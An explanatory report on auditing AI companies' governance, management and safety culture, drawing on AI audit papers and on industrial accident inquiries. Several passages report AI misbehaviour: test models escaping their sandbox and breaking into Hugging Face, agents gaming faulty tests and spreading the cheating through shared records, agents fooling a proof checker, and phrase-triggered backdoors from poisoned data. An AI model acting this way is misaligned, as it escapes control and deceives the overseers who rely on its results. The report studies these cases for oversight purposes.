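# Auditing an AI company's governance, management and safety culture as well as its products

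## What can be audited in an AI company

In an audit, an auditor examines a firm's claims, systems or practices against stated criteria and reports conclusions to people who rely on them. Outside scrutiny of AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind has so far focused mostly on their products, with researchers giving a model questions and tasks and recording what it does. Some researchers propose that auditors should also examine the company itself, including who decides what it releases, how it tracks the risks it knows about, and whether staff who see a problem speak up and are listened to.

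Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces the word "audit" to the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, as Roman officials examined accounts by listening to them. The modern financial audit dates from 1844, when the British Parliament required company directors to issue audited statements to investors. Until the 1980s auditors mostly checked past transactions against a baseline. Since then they have also assessed how a firm handles risks before anything goes wrong. Safety audits began separately in the dangerous workplaces of industrial Britain. Safety auditors compare what a firm does with its own policies and the law.

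### Audits, tests, certificates and inspections

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines terms for auditing "frontier" AI, meaning general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best available. Verifying means checking whether a specific claim is true, such as a company's figure for the computing power it used in training. Evaluating means measuring or analysing the properties of a model or of the organisation that runs it. An audit can involve both, but its defining feature is that a qualified party works systematically from evidence to give others assurance.

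A model evaluation is narrower than an audit because it tests only what a model can do or tends to do. TruthfulQA, for example, uses 817 questions on 38 subjects to produce a percentage score for how truthfully a model answers. An auditor can use such a score as evidence, but the score alone does not show whether anyone at the company read it or had the authority to act on it.

Certification goes further than an audit, because the certifier declares that a product meets a standard. Mökander, Schuett and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Large Language Models*, point out that certification requires a standard fixed in advance and institutions that protect the integrity of the process. Model evaluations cannot yet serve as certification. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, quote the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models,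 as stating in 2024 that evaluations could not give confident assurance that a system is safe.

An auditor's job may be simply to establish facts. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024), in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards*, compare the job with bookkeeping. A firm whose auditor finds debts larger than its assets may be insolvent, but it has not failed its audit, and others decide what happens next. Manheim and colleagues still want some results to count as failures. If a company lies to its auditors, or presents an unsafe system and repairs it during the audit, they think the auditors should report that even after the company has corrected the problem.

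Government inspectors have legal authority. The US Food and Drug Administration regularly inspects drug makers, whether or not they invite it, and publishes the results. An auditor who works by agreement can recommend changes, but the company is responsible for making them. Inspection and auditing overlap in practice, since a government agency can carry out audits itself and a legislature can make them compulsory. New York City, for example, requires independent audits of AI systems that companies use in employment decisions.

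An AI company can be audited by a unit inside the firm or by outsiders. An internal audit unit checks the firm's risk management and reports to the board, independently of the managers it checks. Internal auditors know where to look and have access to documents, but Mökander and colleagues warn that they may collude with the people they are checking, and that executives may ignore advice that threatens the business. External auditors are more credible but often have access to less information. Mökander and colleagues conclude that large language models need external audits. Manheim and colleagues agree, and add that nobody would accept a business refusing an outside audit of its accounts because it had already checked them itself. They would let external auditors work inside the company under confidentiality agreements, provided the agreements are public.

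### Governance, management systems and safety culture

Suppose a tester at an AI company finds, four days before a launch, that the new model will help a user break into a hospital's network if asked in Portuguese.

Governance is the rules and bodies that determine who may make which decisions in a firm, and who checks them. In the example, it determines whether the head of product can launch anyway, or whether a safety committee can hold the release until someone fixes the fault.

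A management system is the set of routines a firm uses to set safety goals, assign tasks, and record and correct problems. When the system works, staff log a tester's report of a problem, assign the repair to a named engineer with a deadline, and have a second person rerun the test before anyone closes the entry.

Safety culture is the shared habits, values and assumptions that determine how much weight safety gets in daily work. For example, it affects whether a tester files a report that could delay a launch, knowing that colleagues have worked weekends to prepare for it and remembering how they treated the last person who caused a delay.

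An auditor can learn much about a company's governance and management from documents such as a charter, a list of who may approve what, and a dated log of faults. Safety culture is harder to assess, and the people who have worked longest on the problem come from nuclear power.

### Where the idea of safety culture comes from

The term "safety culture" first appeared in a 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident by the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, a panel of experts who advise the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It spread quickly, though nobody had said exactly what it meant or how to assess it. In the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991), the group defined it as the traits and attitudes, in organisations and individuals, that put the safety of nuclear plants first and give each safety issue as much attention as its importance deserves. A 2016 version of the definition,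 which appears in ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019), a glossary entry on radiological protection, refers to protection and safety in general rather than nuclear plants.

The 1991 definition is broader than the everyday sense of "culture". It covers both the framework that managers build and how staff respond to it, so it overlaps with governance and management systems. The group also expected large operators to have independent internal units that scrutinise safety practice and report to senior management. Something close to internal audit was therefore part of the idea early on.

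Its members expected every reader to claim to be doing all this already, so they added a long list of questions that organisations could use to examine themselves. They justified the list on the premise that attitudes are intangible but have tangible effects, which an observer can use to test the underlying attitudes. Any audit of culture depends on this premise. They also warned that good procedures are not enough if staff follow them mechanically.

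For a theory of what lies beneath, the IAEA later turned to Edgar Schein, an organisational psychologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Schein distinguished three levels of culture:

- **Artefacts** are what a visitor can see and hear, such as the layout of an office or the way people behave in a meeting.
- **Espoused values** are what people say they stand for.
- **Basic assumptions** are beliefs that members of a group take so much for granted that they rarely state or question them.

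The IAEA's training guide *Safety culture in nuclear installations* (2002) gives the example of an organisation that declares safety a priority while its employees take risks to meet production targets. The mismatch is a sign that an unstated assumption is driving behaviour. In an AI company, a channel for reporting concerns would be an artefact. The espoused values might appear in its safety framework, which is its published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models. An assumption, which few companies would put in writing, could be that delay achieves nothing because a competitor will release the same thing next month anyway.

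Nuclear regulators have had to work out how much of a safety culture they can inspect. The IAEA's guidance *Regulatory Oversight of Safety Culture in Nuclear Installations* (2013) compares the three levels of culture to an iceberg, in which values are hard to reach and assumptions harder still. ENSI, the Swiss nuclear regulator, similarly holds in *Oversight of Safety Culture in Nuclear Installations* (2016) that ordinary supervision can observe and assess part of a safety culture, but that values call for a different approach.

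Schein came to doubt that "safety culture" is a single thing. *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture* (Schein, 2014) argued that culture belongs to a group, whereas safety is a goal that a group's assumptions make easier or harder to reach. Most organisations contain several groups. Executives attend to finances, engineers want to design human error out of the system, and operators cope with whatever the designers did not foresee. If AI companies are similarly divided, an auditor who interviews only the safety researchers may learn little about how the product team thinks.

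Culture also differs from climate, which is the atmosphere in an organisation at a given moment, as its members perceive it. People are more aware of climate than of their culture, and climate changes faster. A round of layoffs could lower morale within days without changing anyone's assumptions about launch dates. In practice, safety climate is what staff say about safety at work when surveyed, so it can be measured. But Schein objected that surveys sold as measures of culture mostly record how employees feel about their organisation. To find a group's assumptions, he preferred to bring members together and ask them why they break certain rules.

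### Three layers of AI audit

Mökander and colleagues made the best-known attempt to cover both the company and its products in one scheme, dividing the auditing of large language models into three layers.

| Layer | Object | What auditors look at | Access they need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance audit | The company that develops the model | Procedures, incentives, accountability, quality management | Facilities, documents and staff, as well as training data |
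| Model audit | The model, after initial training and before release | Performance, robustness, leakage of training data, truthfulness | The model and its training data |
| Application audit | A product that uses the model | Legality of its purpose, effects on users over time | Often only inputs, outputs and public documentation |

In the governance audit, auditors review whether the company's structures can detect the risks specific to language models. They also assemble a dated record of how the company developed the model and map who is responsible for what, so that any failure can be traced to someone. The full report goes to management and directors and usually stays private.

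Each layer of auditing informs the others. If a model audit finds that a model is weak on medical questions, auditors of a health app that runs on it can check whether the app's makers allowed for that weakness. Records of the app's failures go back to the model's developer, and the governance audit checks whether the developer has a procedure for using them. Mökander and colleagues would require governance and model audits of every company that develops and distributes large language models, and would use application audits more selectively.

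They expect the governance layer to bear fairly directly on malicious use and leaks of sensitive data, because a company's licensing terms and data handling affect both. They expect it to have only an indirect effect on discrimination or misinformation, which they leave mainly to the other two layers.

They do not ask governance auditors to assess culture. Incentives and accountability are closely related to it, but a company can have good written policies on both while its testers keep quiet. Mökander connects culture to AI auditing in the review published the same year. Most accidents with engineered systems come from flawed requirements or handling mistakes rather than broken parts, so safety auditors try above all to assess and improve an organisation's culture. On this reasoning, AI auditors have to consider culture too.

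### The claim that an audit must cover the firm

Manheim and colleagues write that a sufficient audit must extend to "the firm and its governance, management, and culture". They would like auditing to inform everything from a company's strategic goals to its monitoring. They suggest that auditors might check, for example, the company's internal systems for reporting risks.

All of this takes up three paragraphs of a paper that is mainly about standards for AI audits. The paper argues that fixed standards go out of date too fast and do harm as they multiply, and that a permanent board should keep revising them. Elsewhere it argues that AI developers should learn from aviation and nuclear power, where safety culture is an established concern. But it offers no evidence from AI companies that auditing governance or culture finds problems that tests of models miss, so the claim is closer to a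 proposal than to a finding.

Manheim and colleagues argue that an audit is insufficient unless it examines the company itself, however good its technical tests. They also call the evaluation of models critical, and do not claim that examining the company is enough on its own. Their argument would be wrong if tests of models could supply all the assurance that outsiders need. It could also be right but of little use, if auditors cannot learn much about a company's culture or if companies do not change their behavior after an audit.

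According to the paper, where people regard audits as hostile or unnecessary, knowing about a problem does not lead anyone to fix it, and staff may deceive the auditors so they can get on with their work. Audits therefore work best in firms that already care about safety. A company with a poor culture most needs an audit but is likely to benefit least from it.

As of mid-2026, audits of organisational safety were still uncommon at AI companies. Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments rely on public information and publicly available products. They define four "AI Assurance Levels" by how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve. They consider the first level the peak of current practice. At this level, auditors still depend heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The second level, which they recommend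 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information and a fuller assessment of risks across the company. They say the two highest levels are not yet feasible.

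## Why testing the models may not be enough

Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing the firm at greater length than Manheim and colleagues do. They describe an auditor who tests a model carefully and reports the result accurately, but still leaves readers with a false picture of the company. They call this an abstraction error, meaning a wrong conclusion about a whole firm drawn from a correct finding about one part of it. The current focus on models and the habit of assessing each one only once make this error more likely.

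Brundage and colleagues describe four ways the error can arise, and recent incidents and experiments provide an example of each. But better testing would help with all four, and only some of the remedies require an auditor to study the firm.

### Four ways to be right about a part and wrong about the firm

Besides its main product, an AI company runs many systems the public doesn't see, including research prototypes, previews for business partners, variants for particular customers, and internal tools with wider permissions than the public version. An auditor who examines only the main product may miss a riskier system elsewhere, a mistake that Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness".

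In July 2026, during an internal test of hacking ability, two OpenAI models escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) stated that one of the two was a research prototype that it had never intended to release. OpenAI had also switched off the safeguards it applies to public products, to measure the models' full abilities. In a later technical report, the company attributed much of the activity to the prototype and concluded that its production safeguards would have detected the incident. An auditor could therefore have tested the public product with its safeguards on, correctly found it well controlled, and missed a greater danger in the research department.

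OpenAI had released the second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so tests of public models had some relevance. By the time of OpenAI's statement, the UK's AI Security Institute had found that models such as Sol were increasingly able to sustain long and complex cyber operations. Outsiders could learn from this finding what the model could do, but not where OpenAI would run it or with which safeguards.

One remedy is to test more models, but outsiders need the company's records to find out which models exist. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine computing hardware partly for this reason. A company that cannot account for how it used its hardware may have trained or run a model it has not mentioned.

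An unchanged model can behave differently when the company changes the settings around it, such as its standing instructions, the filters on its inputs and outputs, the tools it can use, and what it remembers between conversations. Brundage and colleagues call such changes "configuration drift" and warn that they can make an accurate test result out of date.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, measured how much a single sentence in the instructions can change the behavior of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. Vaid gave the agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty and rejected correct code. An agent could submit correct code anyway, report the faulty test, or cheat by writing code designed only to pass, which the instructions forbade. When the instructions also said that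 code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated (44%). Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents in a comparison group cheated (6%), though they belonged to teams that had not yet submitted anything. An evaluator who tested the model without the sentence would have reported a cheating rate of 6% for a product whose users might face 44%.

Larger changes are common. Manheim and colleagues point out that in less than a year OpenAI replaced the model behind ChatGPT and then added the ability to read and produce images. Outsiders can also change what a model does. In early 2023 programmers released AutoGPT, which linked several copies of a language model to carry out plans with many steps. According to Manheim and colleagues, no internal audit of the model had tested for that use.

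Testers could repeat their work after each change if the company told them about it. Brundage and colleagues report that companies frequently update their systems without giving outside assessors access to reassess the risks. An auditor examining the company could check whether anyone has to approve a change to a filter and whether anyone retests the product afterwards.

Safe parts can also make an unsafe whole. Vaid tested agents running on one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, both alone and in teams. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. The teams shared a record of each member's code, with every entry labelled accepted or rejected. In teams, 4% of agents cheated when the record held only honest work, and 94% cheated when it held a teammate's accepted cheat.

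Adding a safeguard had only a limited effect. In a further experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and worked almost perfectly as a component, approving only 1 of 172 cheats. But the rejected cheats stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that could then see one also cheated. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often this happens in real products.

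*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves formally that two agents can together reach a forbidden outcome that neither can reach alone. The proof needs only three capabilities, the third of which requires both of the others. For example, one agent might be able to read customer records but not send anything outside the company, while another can send messages but not read the records. Each would pass a test for leaking customer data, yet they could leak it if someone connected them. The proof rules out any general guarantee that separately tested parts will be safe together, but it does not show how often dangerous combinations occur.

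A position paper, *Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), goes further and argues that a group's behaviour depends on how its models are connected, rather than on how large or well aligned they are. In some arrangements, for instance, early judgements spread through the group whether or not they are correct. Vaid's results count against so strong a claim, because the choice of model clearly mattered as well. Agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and they reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which the record held an accepted cheat.

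Connected agents can also check each other. *Can AI agents police each other?* (Kumari, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind study of 100 agents working on mathematical proofs. One agent found a way to fool the automatic proof checker, and the trick spread. But other agents examined suspicious proofs, warned the rest, filed complaints and suggested fixes. Tests of single agents would have missed both the cheating and the other agents' response to it.

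*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises organisations that deploy groups of agents to test how the agents behave together, even if evaluators have judged each one safe. This requires bigger tests, but not a study of any company's culture. The company still matters indirectly, because testers cannot try every combination of agents and need to know which ones the company and its customers use.

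The remaining error concerns security. A company may protect its public service well but leave its research computers and its models' stored weights exposed. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the company's filters.

In October 2026 a security startup called Cathedral reported that its AI agents had broken into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours, after its human researchers had tried for a few days and failed. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, the agents got in through flaws in another supplier's software and reached meeting transcripts, salary information and internal messages. Anthropic replied that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but not source code or model weights. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity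 before Cathedral reported it, and that it had cut off access the same day. No test of Anthropic's models would have found this weakness. The case is mild, however, because the intruders did not reach the assets that matter most for safety. Finding such weaknesses requires hiring people to attempt a break-in, which is also a test, but of the company rather than the model.

### Safety as a property of the whole system

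Researchers in systems safety, a branch of engineering that Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did much to develop, doubt that it would be enough for auditors to respond to the four errors by testing more things. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply Leveson's approach to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. (AUC, or "area under the curve", is a common score for how well a model sorts cases into categories.) Their premise is that safety is a property of the whole system and depends on how its parts interact, so an accident can happen even when every part does exactly what its designers specified.

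An analyst who works this way starts with losses, such as a death or a leak of private data, and then identifies hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss. The analyst then asks what keeps the system out of those states, who is responsible for that, and how they would learn that something had changed. Answering these questions often requires examining the company's management. Component testers, by contrast, start with a specification and check whether a part meets it under conditions that someone anticipated.

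Consider again the hypothetical model that helps a user break into a hospital's network if asked in Portuguese. Suppose the company's filter blocks hacking requests in English, the model understands Portuguese, and the sales team has begun selling the product in Brazil. The filter and the model both meet their specifications, and the sales team is following its plan. The hazard exists because the engineers who specified the filter assumed that users would write in English, and nobody told them about Brazil. A tester who happened to try Portuguese would find the fault, but an analyst who asked how the people who maintain the filter learn about new markets would find its cause, and might find other faults with the same cause.

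Kroll and colleagues accept that tests of components are necessary, but they define an AI system so broadly that it includes approval procedures, incentives and the beliefs of staff. Under that definition, no test of a model could establish that a system is safe, so their conclusion that testing models is not enough follows partly from the definition. They also cite disasters such as Chernobyl and a badly formatted update to a security program that crashed computers worldwide in 2024. These cases show that organisational causes exist, but not what share of the harm from AI has such causes. If a good test of the finished product would reveal nearly every serious fault, their conclusion could be true but make little practical difference.

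Manheim and colleagues give reasons to doubt that testing a model can reveal enough. Someone who tampers with a model's training data may leave no visible sign in the finished model. For example, the model might behave normally unless a user types a particular phrase, which a tester would find only by chance. An auditor could also look for the problem by examining where the company got its data and who was able to alter it. Manheim and colleagues compare AI with medicines and nuclear power, where nobody can tell from the finished product alone whether it is safe, so overseers follow the whole design process.

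Another proposed check is to compare a model's abilities with what its developers predicted before training it. A large difference would be a warning that the developers do not understand what they are building. Outsiders can make this comparison only if the company wrote down its predictions beforehand and lets them see the record.

### What a clean report is worth

Even if tests could find every fault, auditors would still have a reason to examine governance. Brundage and colleagues argue that to judge the documents and results a company supplies, an auditor needs to know who produced them, who was responsible for what, and what incentives the writers had. Knowing about a company's governance therefore helps an auditor decide how far to trust the rest of the evidence.

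Suppose that 20 of every 100 models have a serious fault, and that a company's tests catch 80% of these faults and produce no false alarms. The tests would then find 16 faults and miss 4.

If the company reports every fault it finds, the 80 sound models get a clean report, and so do the 4 whose faults the tests missed. The chance that a model with a clean report has a serious fault is then 4 in 84, or about 5%. If the company reports only half the faults it finds, 8 more faulty models get a clean report and the chance rises to about 13%. If it reports none, every model gets a clean report and readers learn nothing from the tests.

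| Share of discovered faults that the company reports | Faulty models with a clean report | All models with a clean report | Chance of a fault after a clean report |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4 | 84 | About 5% |
| Half | 12 | 92 | About 13% |
| None | 20 | 100 | 20% |

More generally, let *p* be the share of models with a fault, *d* the share of faults that the tests catch, and *r* the share of caught faults that the company reports. The chance that a model with a clean report has a fault is then *p*(1 − *dr*) / (1 − *pdr*). Because *d* and *r* appear only multiplied together, better tests cannot make up for poor reporting. If the tests caught every fault but the company reported only half, the chance would be about 11%, more than double the figure for the weaker tests with full reporting.

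An auditor will rarely know what share of the faults a company finds are reported. Suppose half of all companies report every fault they find, half report none, and the auditor cannot tell which kind this one is. A clean report then leaves a 13% chance of a fault. If the auditor could find out, the chance would be 5% for a company that reports everything and 20% for one that reports nothing. More tests run and reported by the same company would not show which kind it is.

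Firms sometimes find a problem and fail to act on it. Kroll and colleagues cite Silicon Valley Bank, whose risk department found that rising interest rates threatened the bank and then changed the assumptions in its model. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later. They also cite former Facebook employee Frances Haugen's testimony that the company ignored its own researchers' findings about Instagram's effects on teenage girls.

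The calculation assumes that the company controls what readers learn about the tests. If outsiders run the tests and publish everything they find, *r* is 1 for those tests, however secretive the company is. This is a good argument for independent testing, which reduces the need to study governance.

But independent testers depend on the company for access. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to examine a model called Astra before its release, and got four. According to a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Haste lowers *d* rather than *r*, but if it halved the share of faults that testers caught, a clean report would be exactly as weak as if the company had hidden half of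 what they found.

### The case for testing only the products

Someone could accept most of these arguments and still think auditors should concentrate on products, because products are what harm people. A chatbot that gives a teenager dangerous advice does the same damage whether or not its makers hold regular safety meetings, and a badly run company with a safe product has hurt nobody. On this view, auditors should measure a product's safety directly instead of guessing at it from the habits of the people who built it.

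This reasoning works well for a finished product that testers can examine thoroughly. It works less well for harm that occurs before a release, as at Hugging Face, or for next year's model, which nobody can test yet. How a company handles problems probably changes more slowly than its models do, so it may be the best available evidence about future models. Whether it does predict their safety is an empirical question, as is how much serious harm comes from something other than a released product.

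Tests also have the advantage that other people can repeat them. If a company disputes a score, a second laboratory can put the same questions to the same model, whereas an interview with an engineer can't be repeated in the same way. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, an AI research nonprofit, told NPR that evaluations are among the industry's best evidence about the safety of its models. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, another nonprofit, saw fairly strong evidence that current AI systems are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal, which an auditor would be unlikely to learn from a company's organisation chart.

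A test can give the same result every time, however, and still be a poor guide to what happens in use. Mallen also said that it is very difficult to make sure results are informative beyond the settings tested. Evaluators worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass. Results may also become harder to repeat as tests become more realistic. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that moving from single models to larger systems and groups of agents introduces many more sources of variation. If so, the tests that Vaid's findings suggest are needed will be the hardest for other laboratories to reproduce. Researchers could measure how serious this problem is by having separate teams evaluate the same system.

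Judgements of culture are much more subjective. Two auditors might interview the same twenty employees and disagree about whether staff feel free to raise problems. Managers can coach staff before their interviews. An auditor may be lenient because they like the managers, or harsh because they distrust the industry. A company that receives a bad verdict has no obvious way to prove it wrong. If a licence or contract depended on the verdict, the audit would be unfair as well as unreliable.

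Governance and management leave records, so two competent auditors should agree on, for example, whether a safety committee has ever stopped a release or whether customers received the version it approved.

The objection still applies to verdicts on values and unstated assumptions. Even Kroll and colleagues, who want companies to take culture seriously, repeat the sociologist Susan Silbey's warning against treating it as a tool that engineers can install. Auditors could report specific evidence, such as how many testers said they had kept a concern to themselves, without giving the culture an overall grade. Researchers could test whether independent auditors reach the same conclusions about the same firm, and whether the firms they criticise later have more accidents.

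Reviews of firms may also reward paperwork. *The Audit Society* (1997), by Michael Power, an accounting scholar at the London School of Economics, described how auditing had grown explosively in Britain and North America since the early 1980s, spreading from company accounts to medicine, teaching and the environment. Power argued that auditors of complex organisations often check the organisation's own system of controls because the work itself is harder to inspect. Organisations then learn to produce what auditors can check. Some set up an office to deal with the auditors while everyone else carries on as before. In others, staff redirect their work towards whatever the auditors measure. In both cases, the audit may reassure the public while revealing little about what the organisation does.

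The same thing could easily happen at an AI company. It could write a risk policy, appoint a committee and keep perfect minutes while its executives decided every release in a private chat. Engineers who might have been looking for faults would instead spend their time writing records of their checks. With the invented numbers above, an auditor who took the minutes as proof of full reporting would put the chance of a fault at 5% when it was 20%. Outsiders would be worse off than if nobody had examined the company's governance. This would also be an abstraction error, because the auditor would have assumed that the documents showed how the company worked.

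Testing only a company's products does not entirely prevent a show of compliance. Developers can train a model to do well on tests they know about, and Kroll and colleagues count model-focused auditing among the rituals performed without evidence that they reduce risk. Auditors of a company can make such a show harder to stage by starting from events instead of documents. They might choose a fault that a product test revealed, find out who first noticed it, and trace the messages and decisions that followed. Product tests would then help auditors check the company's account of itself.

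Tracing faults in this way costs much more than reading a policy, and a determined company could still delete messages or coach witnesses. Whether it is worth the expense depends partly on how often serious accidents have organisational causes that tests would have missed. Investigators in older industries have spent decades trying to establish how often that happens.

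## What accident inquiries in other industries found

Official accident inquiries can show whether anyone could have found the organisational causes beforehand, and sometimes whether anyone tried. Investigators have examined management as well as machinery at an oil refinery, a nuclear power plant, an aircraft manufacturer and a company that took paying passengers to the wreck of the Titanic.

### The explosion at Texas City

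On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City restarted a distillation tower after maintenance. For more than three hours they pumped in flammable liquid without draining any, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling and an alarm failed to sound. The tower overfilled, liquid shot out of a vent stack, and an idling truck probably ignited the vapour. The explosion killed 15 contractors working in and around temporary trailers near the stack and injured 180 people.

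For its *BP Texas City Final Investigation Report* (2007), the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency, held 370 interviews, reviewed more than 30,000 documents, tested instruments and examined computer records of five years of start-ups. Five months after the explosion at Texas City, the Board had urged BP to commission an outside review of its safety culture. BP then formed and funded the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), according to the Board's announcement of its own findings. The panel is usually called the Baker Panel after its chairman, former US Secretary of State James Baker, and its 11 members included the systems safety engineer Nancy Leveson. The panel and its staff interviewed more than 700 people at BP's five US refineries and in its corporate offices, and about 7,500 employees and contractors answered an anonymous survey. Under its terms of reference,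 the panel was not to assign blame or repeat the Board's search for the causes of the explosion.

BP watched the injury rate more closely than any other safety measure, and at its Texas City refinery that rate had been improving before the explosion. In July 2004 the refinery's managers reported their best rate ever to the head of BP's refining and marketing business. Federal workplace inspectors had visited several times, mostly after deaths, without recognising that a catastrophe was likely. After the explosion they found 301 wilful violations, and BP paid a $21 million fine.

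Reviews of the refinery's management and equipment had been far more alarming, as the Board's account of them shows.

| Date | Review | What it found | How BP responded |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2002 | Study ordered by the local director | Over 80 hydrocarbon leaks in two years; serious concern about a major accident | Spending mostly on docks, tanks and utilities, not on the units that process oil |
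| September 2003 | Audit against BP's own safety policy | Equipment in poor condition; managers tolerated overdue safety work | A programme to make workers follow rules |
| March 2004 | Internal auditors' summary of 35 audits across BP | Widespread tolerance of rule-breaking; poor understanding of major hazards | Reviews centred on personal safety |
| January 2005 | Survey of 1,080 employees and 112 interviews by the Telos Group, a consultancy | Pressure for production, too few staff, and exceptional fear of a catastrophe | Local managers accepted the findings |

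The Telos study came close to the kind of audit that Manheim and colleagues want for AI companies. The refinery's head commissioned it to learn the "brutal facts" about management and culture. Workers told the consultants that managers worried too much about seat belts and too little about catastrophic accidents. The consultants said they had never seen an organisation change leaders so often in so short a time. The refinery's head called the evidence strong and clear and summarised it for supervisors six days before the explosion.

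Earlier audits of BP had found most of the weaknesses that the Board later identified, but they had not singled out the tower. A 2004 audit of process safety made no finding specifically about the unit that exploded, although it reported that the refinery had lacked design calculations for many of its pressure relief valves for about ten years. These audits gave BP good reason to inspect its equipment urgently, but they did not identify which equipment would fail.

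The Baker Panel also criticized BP's regular safety audits. They mainly checked whether each refinery had the management systems that the law required, rather than whether those systems worked, and they relied heavily on internal auditors. The same findings came up repeatedly because nobody had corrected the causes. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reported a similar problem with paperwork at Texas City, where staff ticked off critical steps in the start-up procedure that nobody had completed.

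The Board traced much of the danger to decisions about money. Maintenance spending fell by 41% between 1992 and 1999, first under the refinery's previous owner, Amoco. In 1999 BP told its refineries to cut costs by 25%. The head of another refinery thought this unsafe and refused to make the full cut, while Texas City came close to the target. In late 2004, a year in which three workers had died at Texas City, BP's refining executives asked for a further 25% cut. The head of Texas City objected and got less than half of the money restored. Staff bonuses there depended 50% on costs and 10% on safety, which was measured only by the injury rate.

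The Texas City refinery's safety plan for 2005 recorded that people were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences. The refinery had investigated only two of eight earlier releases from the same vent system as safety incidents. Some bad news also didn't reach senior management. A 2004 report to BP's chief executive praised progress on safety in the refining and marketing business but left out the three deaths at Texas City.

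The two inquiries differ on how much to blame cost-cutting. The Board concluded that cost-cutting had impaired safety. The Baker Panel agreed that BP had not always provided enough resources, but lacked the information to say whether the company had ever deliberately withheld safety funding to cut costs. An auditor could have the same difficulty at an AI company, where it may be easy to show that a safety team was understaffed but much harder to show why.

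### What an injury rate leaves out

BP's injury rate was the number of recordable injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers. Such injuries mostly come from falls, vehicle accidents and other mishaps that hurt one person at a time. Explosions have different causes, such as corroded pipes, failed alarms and overfilled vessels. Safety engineers therefore distinguish personal safety from process safety, which is the prevention of fires, explosions and accidental releases of chemicals. A refinery can reduce injuries from falls by requiring harnesses, yet still fail to inspect its pipes.

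Major accidents are also too rare for a few years of statistics to reveal the risk. Suppose two refineries each have 20 injuries a year, but one has a 1% chance of a major explosion each year and the other has a 5% chance. The first has a 95% chance of getting through five years without an explosion, and the second still has a 77% chance. If neither had an explosion in that time, an observer couldn't easily tell which was more dangerous. If the second refinery then halved its injuries by teaching people to use ladders properly, it would look like the safer of the two.

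Texas City had better warning signs than its injury rate. Between 2002 and 2004, leaks of hazardous material from its equipment rose from 399 to 607 a year. The share of process safety tasks that staff completed on target fell from 95% to 79%, which the manager responsible said happened after BP stopped counting it towards bonuses. In August 2004 the same manager told colleagues that Texas City accounted for more than 90% of the money BP's refineries had lost to process safety failures so far that year.

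The injury rate was misleading. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reports that executives had considered intervening further at the refinery but decided against it because injuries were falling. A bonus that depends on few reported injuries may also discourage people from reporting them, so part of any improvement could be due to underreporting.

An AI company could make a similar mistake with its chatbot's rate of harmful answers. These answers are common enough to measure, and engineers can reduce them without making the model's weights any harder to steal.

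### The hole in the Davis-Besse reactor

In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant in Ohio, were repairing a cracked tube in the lid of the reactor vessel when the tube tipped sideways. Around it they found a cavity the size of a pineapple. Acid in the cooling water had leaked through the crack and eaten through more than six inches of steel, down to a thin stainless steel lining not designed to hold the pressure. Nobody was hurt, but if the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) later estimated, with considerable uncertainty, that the plant could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the lid failed.

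The NRC had consistently rated the plant's operator, FirstEnergy, a "good performer" during the years when the corrosion was probably spreading. *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a review by Congress's auditors at the General Accounting Office (GAO), found that this rating had led to fewer inspections and fewer questions. The rating had therefore made it less likely that anyone would find evidence against it. Meanwhile, the NRC's regional managers were concentrating on plants that had known problems.

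There were visible signs of the problem. In spring 2000, an NRC inspector who worked at the plant learned of acid deposits on the lid but did not investigate or tell a supervisor. Deposits had also clogged air monitors. FirstEnergy had removed about 900 pounds of boric acid from the lid by the time it found the cavity.

The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, completed in September 2002, concluded that the damage was preventable. Task force members visited the plant three times, reviewed records, and interviewed staff there and in all four of the NRC's regional offices. They found that managers had treated the symptoms of problems to limit lost production, had put up with degraded equipment for years, and had not asked enough questions. They also found weaknesses in the programme for handling employees' safety concerns and in the plant's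 assessments of its own safety. But the task force mainly examined the regulator's conduct, and GAO did not evaluate FirstEnergy because federal investigators were looking into its possible liability. These two inquiries therefore provide less evidence than the Texas City reports about how a company treated objectors.

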